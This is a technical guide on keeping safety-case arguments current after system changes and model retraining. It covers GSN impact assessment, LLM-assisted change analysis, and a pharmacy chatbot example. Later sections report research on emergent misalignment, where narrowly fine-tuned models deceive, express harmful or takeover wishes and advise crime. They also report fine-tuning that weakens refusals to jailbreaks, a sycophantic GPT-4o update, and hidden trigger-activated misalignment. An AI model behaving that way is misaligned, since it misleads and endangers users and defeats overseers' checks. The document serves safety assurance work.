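Kelly and McDermid acknowledge two main limitations. One is that some dependencies lie outside the argument. A fault tree may use figures from an analysis of component failures, but a GSN diagram normally shows only which claims the fault tree and the analysis each support. An engineer who marks the component analysis and follows the diagram's links might never reach the fault tree. Kelly and McDermid say that engineers have to resolve such dependencies before turning to the diagram. Engineers can record them in the input manifests that Jaradat, Graydon and Bate later proposed. In the pharmacy's case, a study of the judge model's accuracy might be stored in a folder that no element cites. If someone discredits the study, the engineer has to know that the report on the 3,000 questions relied on it.

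The other limitation is that the diagram may not match the full safety case. Somebody might repair the diagram but leave an old promise about milligrams in an appendix. Kelly and McDermid recommend labeling each element of the diagram with the corresponding sections of the document, so that an engineer who changes one can find the other.

A diagram can also match the document and still contain too little reasoning. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published framework for AI safety cases in which evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between. After an update, an engineer could follow the link from the evidence to the claim but would have no explanation of why the evidence was enough before the update, and so no good way to judge whether it still is.

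Kelly and McDermid found that engineers could follow the steps by hand only for trivially simple examples, and they built the steps into a software tool, the Safety Argument Manager. The tool prompts the engineer to consider every potential effect, and the engineer chooses which paths to follow. A more recent tool, ExplicitCase, colors a challenged element red and the elements it may affect yellow, according to fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance*.

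## Automate the impact assessment

With Kelly and McDermid's tool, the engineer had to decide how far each challenge spread, which takes a long time in an argument with hundreds or thousands of elements. Kokaly and colleagues designed an algorithm, GSN Impact Assessment (GSN-IA), that traces the effects of a change automatically. It marks every element of the argument for revision, rechecking or reuse, and the engineer works from these marks.

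### How GSN-IA works

The algorithm needs five inputs:

- a model of the old system, meaning engineering diagrams that software can read
- a model of the new system
- a list of the parts that engineers added, deleted or modified
- the trace links between the argument and the old system
- the argument, in GSN

It also needs a slicer, a program that starts from one part of a system and finds every other part that the change might affect. GSN-IA then works in six steps:

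1. Drop the trace links to deleted parts, so that the rest can serve for the new system.
2. Slice both versions of the system, starting from the parts that changed.
3. Follow the trace links from everything in the slices to the argument, and mark the elements found there "recheck".
4. Change the mark to "revise" for elements that link directly to a deleted or modified part.
5. Spread "recheck" marks through the argument.
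6. Mark everything else "reuse".

Slicing finds effects that a simple lookup would miss. For example, the pharmacy's filter might now recognize tablets by looking up their strength in a product database, and somebody might change the database's format. The claim that the filter blocks overdose advice is linked to the filter but may not be linked to the database. A slicer would find that the filter reads the database, and the filter's link would then lead to the claim.

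The fifth step adapts Kelly and McDermid's rules. A program can't use an engineer's judgment to decide how far doubt should spread, so GSN-IA limits it with the following rules. An element marked "revise" passes a "recheck" mark to its immediate neighbors, above and below. A context element passes it to everything that cites or inherits the context. An element marked "recheck" passes the mark only upward, from evidence to claims and from claims to the conclusions they support. A stale test report therefore casts doubt on the top claim, but not on every other branch beneath it.

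### What soundness depends on

Kokaly (2019), in *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems*, proves that the general version of the algorithm is sound, meaning it misses no affected element, under two main conditions. The slicer must find every part of the system that the change affects, and every element of the argument that names a part of the system must be linked to it.

The proof covers deleted and modified parts but not all the effects of added ones. If the pharmacy gives its chatbot a new tool, the algorithm can flag existing claims that the tool affects, but it can't detect that the argument needs a new claim about the tool.

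Those conditions are hard to meet. In one of Kokaly's examples, one part of a car turns the headlights on in the dark and another turns them off after the driver leaves. The two can interfere, so a change to one can make a claim about the other false. GSN-IA finds this only if the slicer's input includes the interaction. Likewise, if neither the system model nor the trace links recorded the milligram assumption, GSN-IA would mark the pharmacy's filter claim "reuse" after the model was fine-tuned to be friendlier. The proof would still be correct, because the pharmacy would not have met the proof's conditions.

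Automated impact assessment flags claims about a whole system too often. Kokaly gives the example of a claim that 99.5 percent of collisions at 80 kilometers per hour will not kill a passenger. Because the claim refers to the vehicle, the assessment flags it after any change to the vehicle, even a new headlight color. Retraining a model causes the same problem for almost every claim about the model's behavior.

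### The sliding door

Kokaly and colleagues apply GSN-IA to the powered sliding door, which must not open when the car is going faster than 15 kilometers per hour. A control unit checks the speed before powering the door's motor. A redundant switch on the power line also checks the speed and cuts the power if the car is going too fast. The engineers remove this switch.

Claims B3 to B6 mention the switch, so the algorithm marks them and their four items of evidence "revise". Claim B2 is about the control unit. The slicer finds that the control unit is connected to the switch, so the algorithm marks B2 "recheck", along with three other elements. The result is 8 elements to revise and 4 to recheck.

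Claim B1 receives the label "reuse" because it has no link to the system model. But a later example in the paper phrases B1 as a claim about the speed information that reaches the same control unit. With a link to that unit, B1 would have been a fifth element to recheck. The result therefore depends on which links someone chose to draw, even in this small example.

Kokaly and colleagues estimate the engineers' work with a formula:

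cost = revision price × (claims and contexts to revise + identifiers to revise in them + evidence and strategies to revise) + recheck price × elements to recheck.

An identifier is a phrase that names something in the system, such as "Redundant Switch". If a trace link attaches to a whole claim, the engineer has to examine every identifier in it. If the link attaches to one identifier, the engineer can leave the others alone. With a revision costing 2 units and a recheck 1, the two kinds of link give these totals:

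| Work | Identifiers in the claim | Cost with links to whole claims | Cost with links to identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise B3 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Revise B4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Revise B5 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Revise B6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Revise four items of evidence | – | 8 | 8 |
| Recheck four elements | – | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | 48 | 28 |

The finer links save 20 units, although the algorithm still marks the same 12 elements. Kokaly and colleagues require a recheck after every revision but do not count it separately, so the totals omit it. Including those eight rechecks would raise the totals to 56 and 36.

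### Six ways to reduce false alarms

Linking to identifiers is one of six techniques that Kokaly and colleagues propose for making GSN-IA more precise. Each technique uses extra knowledge to remove unnecessary work and stays sound only if that knowledge is correct.

| Technique | Example | Condition for staying sound |
|---|---|---|
| Link to identifiers instead of whole elements | Revise only the words "Redundant Switch" in a claim that also names the speed sensor's control unit | The new links cover everything the old ones did |
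| Record which kinds of change matter to each link | A new door state, "stuck", does not affect a claim about what happens when the door is "open" | Experts have classified the changes correctly |
| Use the logic of the strategy | If any one of six claims is enough, doubt about two of them leaves the conclusion standing | The strategy has a known logical meaning, such as "or" |
| Skip the recheck after a harmless revision | Renaming the switch everywhere changes a claim's wording but not its truth | Experts know which changes affect truth, and the trace links are complete |
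| Ignore changes that strengthen evidence | Tests that showed 90 percent accuracy now show 100 percent, and the claim requires 90 | Experts know which changes to evidence matter to each claim |
| Apply the car standard's rules on integrity levels | Removing a backup raises the rigor that another claim needs without changing the claim | The standard's tables and rules are themselves sound |

Kokaly and colleagues calculate a saving only for links to identifiers. Three of the other techniques depend on tables that experts fill in, and a wrong entry would hide an impact every time that kind of change occurred. Small differences in wording also matter, since the "stuck" state affects a claim about a door that is "not closed" but not one about a door that is "open".

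Using the logic of a strategy is risky for a different reason, which is that GSN-IA treats every claim as either true or false. If two independent arguments support a conclusion and one comes into doubt, the conclusion keeps its "reuse" mark, even though there is now less reason to believe it. Kokaly and colleagues acknowledge this and leave degrees of confidence for later work. This gap is serious for AI systems, where most evidence comes from samples and supports a claim only to some degree.

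The technique based on integrity levels carries over well. ISO 26262 grades the rigor a safety requirement needs from A, the lowest, to D. The door's safety goal is level C. Because the switch backed up the control unit, the engineers could assign level B to the control unit's requirement and level A to the switch's. Without the switch, the control unit's requirement must return to level C, which requires an additional kind of test.

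The pharmacy would face the same problem if it removed its filter. Suppose at most one answer in 100,000 is allowed to give a customer overdose advice. With a filter that catches 99 percent of overdoses, the model can err once in 1,000 answers and still meet that limit. Without the filter, the model itself can err only once in 100,000. The claim would still be about the model's error rate, but the old test would be far too small to support it. To have the same confidence as before, the testers would need to ask about 300,000 questions and find no overdose advice in the answers.

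### Trying it on a larger system

Kokaly and others built the algorithm into a tool called MMINT-A. It splits "recheck" into two marks, one for elements whose wording may be wrong and one for elements whose wording is fine but may have lost its support. The tool also lists the cause of each mark, so an engineer can see, for example, that a claim needs revision because somebody deleted the audible alarm.

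Kokaly tested MMINT-A on a system that helps a driver stay in lane. The system had nine design models and a safety case of 100 elements.

| Change | Revise | Recheck | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the audible alarm | 4 | 10 | 18 |
| Modify the path prediction system | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Modify how lane centering turns off | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Modify how lane keeping turns off | 0 | 28 | 28 |

No element of the safety case had a direct link to the path prediction system, so looking it up would have returned nothing. MMINT-A sliced the design models and found 20 elements to recheck, more than it flagged after the alarm's deletion. The two rows about turning off show that the tool can also compare how much rechecking possible changes would require, before anyone makes them.

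These figures are 72 to 82 percent lower than the 100 units Kokaly assumed for manual work. But that baseline is what she calls a worst case, in which an engineer without the tool rechecks every element. She also linked the safety case to the design only where the connection was apparent, and acknowledges that the links are incomplete. The experiment therefore shows that the tool produces short lists, but not that the lists are complete.

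### What the other methods offered

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 26 approaches from 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020. Fifteen of the approaches found only the elements that a change affects directly, while eight followed the effects through the argument. According to the review, only three of those eight avoided false alarms, and one of the three is Cârlan's own approach, checkable safety cases. Accurate methods tended to cover only particular kinds of change or system, and none of the 26 handled a changed contextual assumption.

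Kokaly evaluated 37 safety case tools and found that about half supported maintenance only by letting people edit the argument, with no guidance on which parts a change had affected.

### Measure the size of an impact

Only 2 of the 26 approaches measured how large an impact was. One is a proposal to calculate how a change affects confidence in the argument, but Cârlan and colleagues found no details of how to do it. The other, Jaradat and Bate's SANESAM, applies sensitivity analysis to fault trees to calculate how much worse each component can become before the system exceeds its safety limit.

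The sliding door can illustrate this, with invented failure rates. Suppose the door can move at speed if the speed sensor's control unit fails, or if both the door's control unit and the redundant switch fail. The yearly probabilities are 0.0004 for the speed unit and 0.01 each for the door's control unit and the switch. If the failures are independent, the chance of the hazard is about

0.0004 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0005.

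If the limit is 0.001, the speed unit's probability of failure could rise to 0.0009, or the door control unit's to 0.06, before the system exceeded it. Engineers record these maximums in safety contracts, which state the conditions under which a claim remains supported. If a replacement speed unit fails with a probability of 0.0007, they update the system's estimated probability of failure to 0.0008 and leave the higher claims unchanged. If they remove the switch, the estimate rises to 0.0104, about ten times the limit. GSN-IA would show which elements the removal affects but not how badly it breaks the argument.

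Each maximum assumes that the other components stay the same. If the speed unit and the door's control unit both reached their maximums, the chance of the hazard would be 0.0015, which is over the limit. Engineers therefore have to recalculate the contracts after each change they accept.

The method needs a failure rate for every component, before and after the change. Manufacturers can estimate hardware failure rates from tests and repair records. The pharmacy could put its model's error rate and its filter's miss rate into a similar formula, but after retraining, it would not know either rate until it tested again.

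### Regenerate the argument instead

Some methods regenerate the affected part of the argument instead of tracing a change through the old one. Engineers write a pattern with blanks, such as "Tool X cannot reveal a customer's medical history", and a program fills the blanks from a list of the system's tools. When somebody adds a tool, the program generates a claim for it. This covers additions, which GSN-IA handles poorly.

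Cârlan and colleagues describe two ways to decide when to regenerate. A method by Hawkins and others links the blanks directly to the design models and fills them again after any change, even one that doesn't affect the argument. The tool AdvoCATE stores only the names of the parts, so an engineer has to decide whether a change calls for regeneration.

Regenerating an argument updates its wording but does not make its claims true. A program could replace "checkpoint 14" with "checkpoint 15" throughout the pharmacy's argument while the test report still described checkpoint 14. The argument would then look current, making it more dangerous than one that still named the old version.

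*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* combines regeneration with a check of what still holds. It also gives the three verdicts stricter meanings than Kokaly and colleagues do. "Reuse" means that an element still holds, "revise" means that it does not, and "recheck" means that the analysis can't tell. The program goes through the argument twice:

- Working down from the top, it fills in each pattern again for the new system and compares the resulting claims with the old ones. It keeps the claims that match and drops obsolete ones. If the pattern now requires a claim that the argument lacks, the program marks the strategy "revise".
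- Working up from the bottom, it checks whether the old evidence supports the updated claims, then passes the results upward.

A safety case for a medical device might contain one claim for each alarm in the design. If engineers add an alarm, an impact assessment program finds it in the new design and reports that no claim covers it. To save time, the program doesn't automatically repeat every formal proof. Comparing the old and new designs can sometimes show that a proof still applies, and this can take far less computing than proving the property again.

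The method depends on patterns whose logic a program can check. If an engineer wrote a strategy by hand, the program marks it and everything beneath it "recheck". The pharmacy's strategy is an ordinary English sentence, so the program would save the pharmacy almost no work.

### Language models as impact assessors

A language model can read ordinary English and doesn't need trace links. Given a change description that mentions "three tablets", it might flag a conflict with an assumption about milligrams that nobody had linked to the update. *Supporting Change Impact Assessment with LLMs* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues) sets out the opportunities and difficulties of this approach. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a procedure in which an engineer gives the model background on the safety case and describes the update, the model lists the affected elements with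 its reasons, and the engineer revises the argument.

In early tests, this worked for tightly constrained updates, such as typographical changes or replacing one argument pattern with another throughout. Viger gives no accuracy figures, and tests on a wider range of updates were still under way in May 2025.

The closest measurements come from software requirements, which, like claims, are sentences about what a system should do. *DRILS* uses several language models. One rewrites each requirement so that it makes sense on its own. Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o then separately list the requirements that a change affects and give their reasons, using a graph of known dependencies. Gemini 3.5 Flash reads both lists and chooses the final set.

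The researchers tested the method on 31 changes to three car systems with 138 requirements in all. On average, it found 87.1 percent of the affected requirements, and 76.3 percent of the requirements it flagged were affected. A reviewer had to look at only about 6 percent of the requirements for each change. On the same data, an earlier method from *LLM-Driven Cost-Effective Requirements Change Impact Analysis* flagged far more unaffected requirements, and only about 41 percent of the requirements it flagged were affected.

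These results are good for saving time, but they fall well short of soundness. At the same rate, if an update affected 20 elements of a safety case, the analysis would miss two or three of them. The final selection step also discards some correct answers. Before that step, the combined lists from Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o contained 91 percent of the affected requirements, though about four in five entries were false alarms. A safety team might prefer the longer list, because a missed impact is worse than a false alarm.

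When the researchers withheld the models' reasons, confidence scores and suggested locations for each edit, the final selection included only about 72 percent of the affected requirements. The dependency graph also improved the overall balance between missed impacts and false alarms, but people had drawn and checked its links. Language models therefore reduce the need for trace links but don't replace them.

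The researchers wrote the changes themselves and decided which requirements each one affected. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) points out that comparisons of language models often judge how closely their output matches something people made. If the researchers missed an impact that the model found, the score would count the model's answer as a false alarm. Results for cars also may not carry over to other fields. *LOGIC* (2026) introduces a benchmark for tracing changes in aerospace electrical systems.

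Viger and others have more evidence on a related task, in which a language model suggests reasons that a claim might be false. Eight practitioners added about 32 percent of the suggestions to their safety cases, and only about 5 percent could not be fixed. The practitioners and the model each produced some reasons that the other did not.

A language model should therefore only add elements to the list that GSN-IA produces, never remove them. Before relying on the model, a team can test it on past updates whose effects are known. For example, the pharmacy could delete the link between the weights and the milligram assumption from a copy of its trace record, give the language model the description of the fine-tuning for friendliness, and see whether it flags the assumption.

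## Know where retraining breaks these methods

GSN-IA and similar methods find the affected parts of an argument by following links from whatever changed. They save work only if the change leaves most of the system unaffected. Conventional software usually meets this condition, but a retrained model almost never does.

### How software engineers limit the search

A program consists of functions, pieces of code that call one another. Suppose an engineer edits the function in the pharmacy's filter that converts tablets into milligrams. Several sources can show what else the edit might affect:

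- A call graph shows which functions call which. Any function that calls the edited one, directly or through others, may now behave differently.
- Program slicing also follows data. If the edited function stores a number that another part of the program reads later, a slicer finds that part even if neither calls the other.
- Change history shows which files engineers have usually edited together, and can suggest a connection that is hard to find in the code.

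Engineers also use this information for regression test selection, rerunning only the tests that an edit could affect. With a call graph, a program can find these tests by following calls backward from the edited function. *A Large-Scale Study of Call Graph-based Impact Prediction using Mutation Testing* (2018) checked this method by planting small faults in Java programs and comparing the predicted tests with those the faults actually affected. More sophisticated call graphs found more of the affected tests, but the simplest kind gave the best balance between missed impacts and false alarms.

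The usual measures of accuracy are recall and precision. Recall, which *DRILS* calls effectiveness, is the share of all affected elements that the analysis finds. Precision is the share of the impact set that the change actually affected. The impact set here is everything reachable from the change through recorded dependencies.

Real tools vary widely in recall and precision. *Evaluating Heuristics for Iterative Impact Analysis* (2019) cites one method with 78 percent recall and 64 percent precision, and another, for predicting effects on items other than code, with 60 percent recall and 7 percent precision. Even a mediocre tool helps if it narrows the search. If a tool predicts that an edit to a program of 1,000 functions will affect 20 of them, and 13 of those are really affected, its precision is 65 percent and engineers don't have to check the other 980.

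These methods work only if the locality assumption holds, meaning that a change affects only the parts connected to it by known dependencies. This assumption is often safe in ordinary software, because a function that nobody edited normally returns the same outputs as before when given the same inputs.

### Why every claim about behavior is in reach

A language model chooses each token by passing numbers through dozens of layers. Each layer combines the numbers using its weights, so nearly every weight can influence nearly every output. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, but a long answer can draw on many different parts. Each step of ordinary fine-tuning also adjusts most of the weights at once to improve the model's answers to the training examples, and the basic procedure does nothing to preserve its answers to other questions.

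A slicer that started from the pharmacy's retrained weights would therefore return every claim about what the chatbot writes. This result is sound, but if the safety case contained 60 such claims and retraining had made 3 of them false, precision would be 5 percent. The slicer would return the same 60 claims after any retraining, so engineers would not learn which claims to check first.

Linking the dosing claims only to training data about doses would narrow the search, but the link would be based on someone's guess about how training on one topic affects answers on another. Fine-grained links like this could make the locality assumption false. Linking every behavioral claim to the weights keeps the assumption true, but it doesn't narrow the search, because any retraining changes the weights and so flags every claim.

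### Small changes in weights can have large effects

Small weight changes from a light fine-tuning don't justify clearing most claims, because changing even a few weights can severely damage a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in which setting a few specific weights to zero in OLMo-7B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.59 to 42,024. A multiple-choice test showed much less of the damage, with accuracy falling from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. In five other models, removing weights chosen simply because they were large had no measurable effect.

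Counting the changed weights does not help much either. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to solve school math problems. They froze the model's original weights and trained only 10,000 numbers in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The model solved 9.5 percent of the problems before training. After training, it solved 9.8 percent when they picked the 10,000 numbers at random, and 64.2 percent when they picked the ones with the most consistent training signal. The choice usually mattered much less when a model learned by imitating example answers instead.

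A tiny shift can also change an answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. If one token's probability rises from 49.9 to 50.1 percent and the other's falls from 50.1 to 49.9 percent, the model switches to the first token every time, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

### Broad misalignment after narrow training

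The best-known failure of locality is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes how the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect. The measured rate of misaligned answers was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected afterward for interesting behavior, but 6 percent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance.

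The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated correct and incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. An engineer who followed links from "car maintenance" would have had no reason to test the model on that question.

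Superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, can change how retraining affects a model's alignment, and few change descriptions would mention them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single adapter of the smallest kind. They then trained the model on good financial advice, which seemed to realign it within 40 examples and to protect it against a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, bad advice could misalign the model again.

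### How often the effects spread

Some models barely change when retrained. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times, and another three did once. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the intended coding skill.

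Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested a wider range of training data. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that were meant to induce misalignment, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior on questions outside each dataset's subject. They defined the shift in each behavior as

shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate).

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model deceived users in 50 percent of answers before training and 70 percent after, the shift would be 0.4. The table shows averages over the datasets.

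| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

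Gemma-4-31B looks stable on average, but its deception rate rose considerably. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because the model also did worse on ordinary tests. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear pattern with size, and their most affected model has only 14 billion weights. The training data may explain much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein mainly used insecure code, which produced no misaligned answers to the eight original questions in the second study, although discrimination still increased. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that resisted one dataset will resist another.

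Correct training data rarely causes broad misalignment. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on good answers to the same prompts, the shifts were close to zero. Wang and colleagues also tried data written by people, and saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. But these experiments do not show how often ordinary commercial updates have wide effects, because the researchers chose most of the datasets to study misalignment.

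A result that stays stable after retraining can also depend on the settings used in the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. A developer could retrain such a model, see no problem, and then expose the damage months later by turning off reasoning to save money.

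Researchers may eventually be able to predict which questions fine-tuning will affect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helps predict how aligned its answer to each question will be afterward. A team could use such predictions to decide what to test first, but they are not yet a reason to skip the other tests.

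### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 on 100 harmless examples. Attempts to get harmful answers, which had never succeeded before, then succeeded 59.6 percent of the time against one version and 85.7 percent against the other. The models' other skills declined far less, so a team that tested only those skills would have underestimated the damage.

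These rates are much worse than the near-zero shifts Domingues and colleagues measured after training on good answers. One likely reason is that the Llama experiment adjusted all the model's weights, while Domingues and colleagues trained adapters at a low learning rate, which keeps each adjustment small. The studies also used different data and attacks.

Reading the training data may not reveal the risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that software can filter out openly harmful examples but lets through harmless-looking ones, even if they weaken safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which the harmless-looking examples that did the most damage tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. If the pharmacy fine-tuned its chatbot on bulleted instructions for storing medicines, a reviewer would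 have little reason to suspect the format.

### Two updates that caused trouble in use

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

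The tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy, so rerunning all of them would not have been enough to detect it. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and launched it despite the testers' concerns. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

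The other case involves models that had improved in most respects. In July, Ronacher (2026) reported in *Better Models* that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes misused the editing tool in a coding program called Pi. The tool accepts a list of text replacements in a fixed format. In the failures Ronacher inspected, the models wrote the correct replacement but added invented fields, so Pi rejected the request. The older Claude models did not do this.

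When Ronacher continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20 percent of the time. Fresh, single requests to edit a file never reproduced the problem, so a short regression test would have missed it. His main hypothesis is that Anthropic trained the newer models with its own coding program, Claude Code, or something similar. Claude Code quietly discards unknown fields, so the models could succeed in training despite adding them. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check this explanation.

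A developer who builds on a rented model may depend on habits like these without knowing it. Willison (2026) wonders whether programs like Pi should include several editing tools and choose the best one for each model. Developers who did that would have to treat the choice of tool as part of every model update.

### What retraining leaves alone

Some claims remain true after any retraining because they are about the system around the model, not how the model tends to behave. If the chatbot's account has no permission to open customers' medical records, retraining the model doesn't change that. If a pharmacist reads 50 conversations every week, that review continues, although the pharmacist may need to look for different problems.

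The wording of a claim determines how much of it a team can reuse after retraining. The pharmacy could split "the filter blocks overdose advice" into one claim about how the filter handles doses in milligrams and another about how the model writes doses. The team could then reuse the first claim and recheck only the second.

Developers can also enforce a behavior that the model would otherwise only tend to follow. When Ronacher switched on Anthropic's strict mode, the invented fields disappeared from his runs. He believes this mode stops the model from choosing tokens that would break the tool's format. If the mode works reliably, the claim that every request has the right format no longer depends on the model's tendencies. But strict mode constrains only the format of a request, so the model could still ask to edit the wrong file.

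### An argument built around a fixed interface

The Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) applies this idea to automated driving. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues designed it in *The missing link* (2021) as a template for arguing that mistakes by a perception component, such as a car detector, rarely cause crashes. The detector has a fixed interface. It receives sensor data and returns boxes around the objects it finds, and another part of the system decides how to drive.

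The argument divides the risk of a crash into hazardous patterns, each combining a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For each pattern,

crash probability ≤ frequency of the situation × chance of the error sequence × chance that the sequence leads to a crash.

The argument then breaks down the chance of the error sequence by external conditions, such as rain or crowded streets, and calculates it from the single-frame error rate, which engineers can measure with an ordinary test set.

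Salay and colleagues demonstrate this with the example of a car stopped ahead. The detector processes ten frames a second. An interruption in braking becomes dangerous after five frames, and the tracking software keeps a car in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames. The table shows their results, with upper limits that allow for sampling error.

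| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit on miss rate | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives a chance of about one in 10,000 per approach. Salay and colleagues conservatively assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that a stopped car is waiting at every intersection.

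After engineers retrain the detector, the argument keeps its structure. They need to recheck or recalculate only the limits on the single-frame miss rates, and a program can then recalculate the rest. If the upper limit for ordinary scenes rose from 6.7 to 11.0 percent, the same as for crowded ones, the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise about 21-fold, to roughly one in 480.

This presupposes a good deal about the retrained detector:

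- The task stays the same and has a correct answer for every frame.
- The list of patterns covers every dangerous error that the new version can make. The example considers only missed cars, and assumes that the detector gets everything else right about the cars it finds.
- The car meets dangerous situations as often as before. This might change if its driving policy avoids busy roads because the old detector handled them badly.
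- The errors combine in the way that the formula assumes. The example treats misses as independent, but Salay and colleagues note that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame.
- The test frames still represent real driving.

Retraining could undermine the argument without raising the measured miss rate, because the argument assumes that misses are independent. A new version might miss the same 5 percent of cars in every frame and never miss the others. Its miss rate would be 5 percent, slightly better than the old version's, but one approach in 20 would be dangerous instead of about one in 10,000. The team would have to test how misses cluster as well as how often they occur.

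A chatbot that writes free text has no comparable interface, but the pharmacy could create one by having the model choose only the medicine and ordinary software display the dose. The team could then measure how often the model chose the wrong medicine and calculate the risk from that. However, the chatbot could no longer explain doses to customers in its own words.

### Freezing weights and adding adapters

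An adapter seems to confine a change, because the original weights stay exactly as they were. For an input x, a layer with the common kind of adapter, called LoRA, computes

output = Wx + BAx,

where W holds the frozen weights and A and B are two much smaller sets of numbers. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights, while the smallest possible adapter adds only 10,000 numbers. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly, so all the old evidence about the model applies again.

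But while the adapter is active, its output mixes with the frozen layer's and passes into every later layer, so the model's behavior can change even though the original weights are frozen. Domingues and colleagues used adapters in all 104 of their fine-tunes, including those with the largest shifts. Schemes that add a set of adapters, such as *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* (2026), have the same limit. Their adapters start with no effect on the output, but this is no longer guaranteed once training changes them.

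Another approach restricts the direction of the change. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes methods that keep adapter updates within a "safety subspace", a set of directions in the weights that researchers associate with safe behavior. These methods would confine the change only if safety and ordinary skills used separate directions. *SafeTune* (2026) cites evidence that the two can't be separated in a simple linear way, and provides software for testing the methods. Domingues and colleagues note that existing protections reduce emergent misalignment without removing it, and that some only hide it until a particular context triggers it.

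Qwen3.8-27B may be an accidental example of confinement. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters did not touch the part that passes information between tokens. Domingues and colleagues suggest this might explain why the model barely changed, but they did not test it. If they are right, the same restriction might also limit how much the model can learn from useful training.

Confinement is easier to argue when separate software controls which version answers. The pharmacy could use the friendlier adapter for questions about opening hours and switch it off for dosing questions. Suppose the old version gives overdose advice in 0.4 of every 1,000 dosing answers, and the software wrongly sends 1 percent of dosing questions to the friendlier version. Even if the friendlier version gave overdose advice in 5 percent of its answers to those questions, the overall rate would be about 0.9 per 1,000, just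 below the pharmacy's limit. The testers could show that the friendlier version's rate is below 5 percent by asking it about 60 dosing questions, instead of 3,000, and getting no overdose advice.

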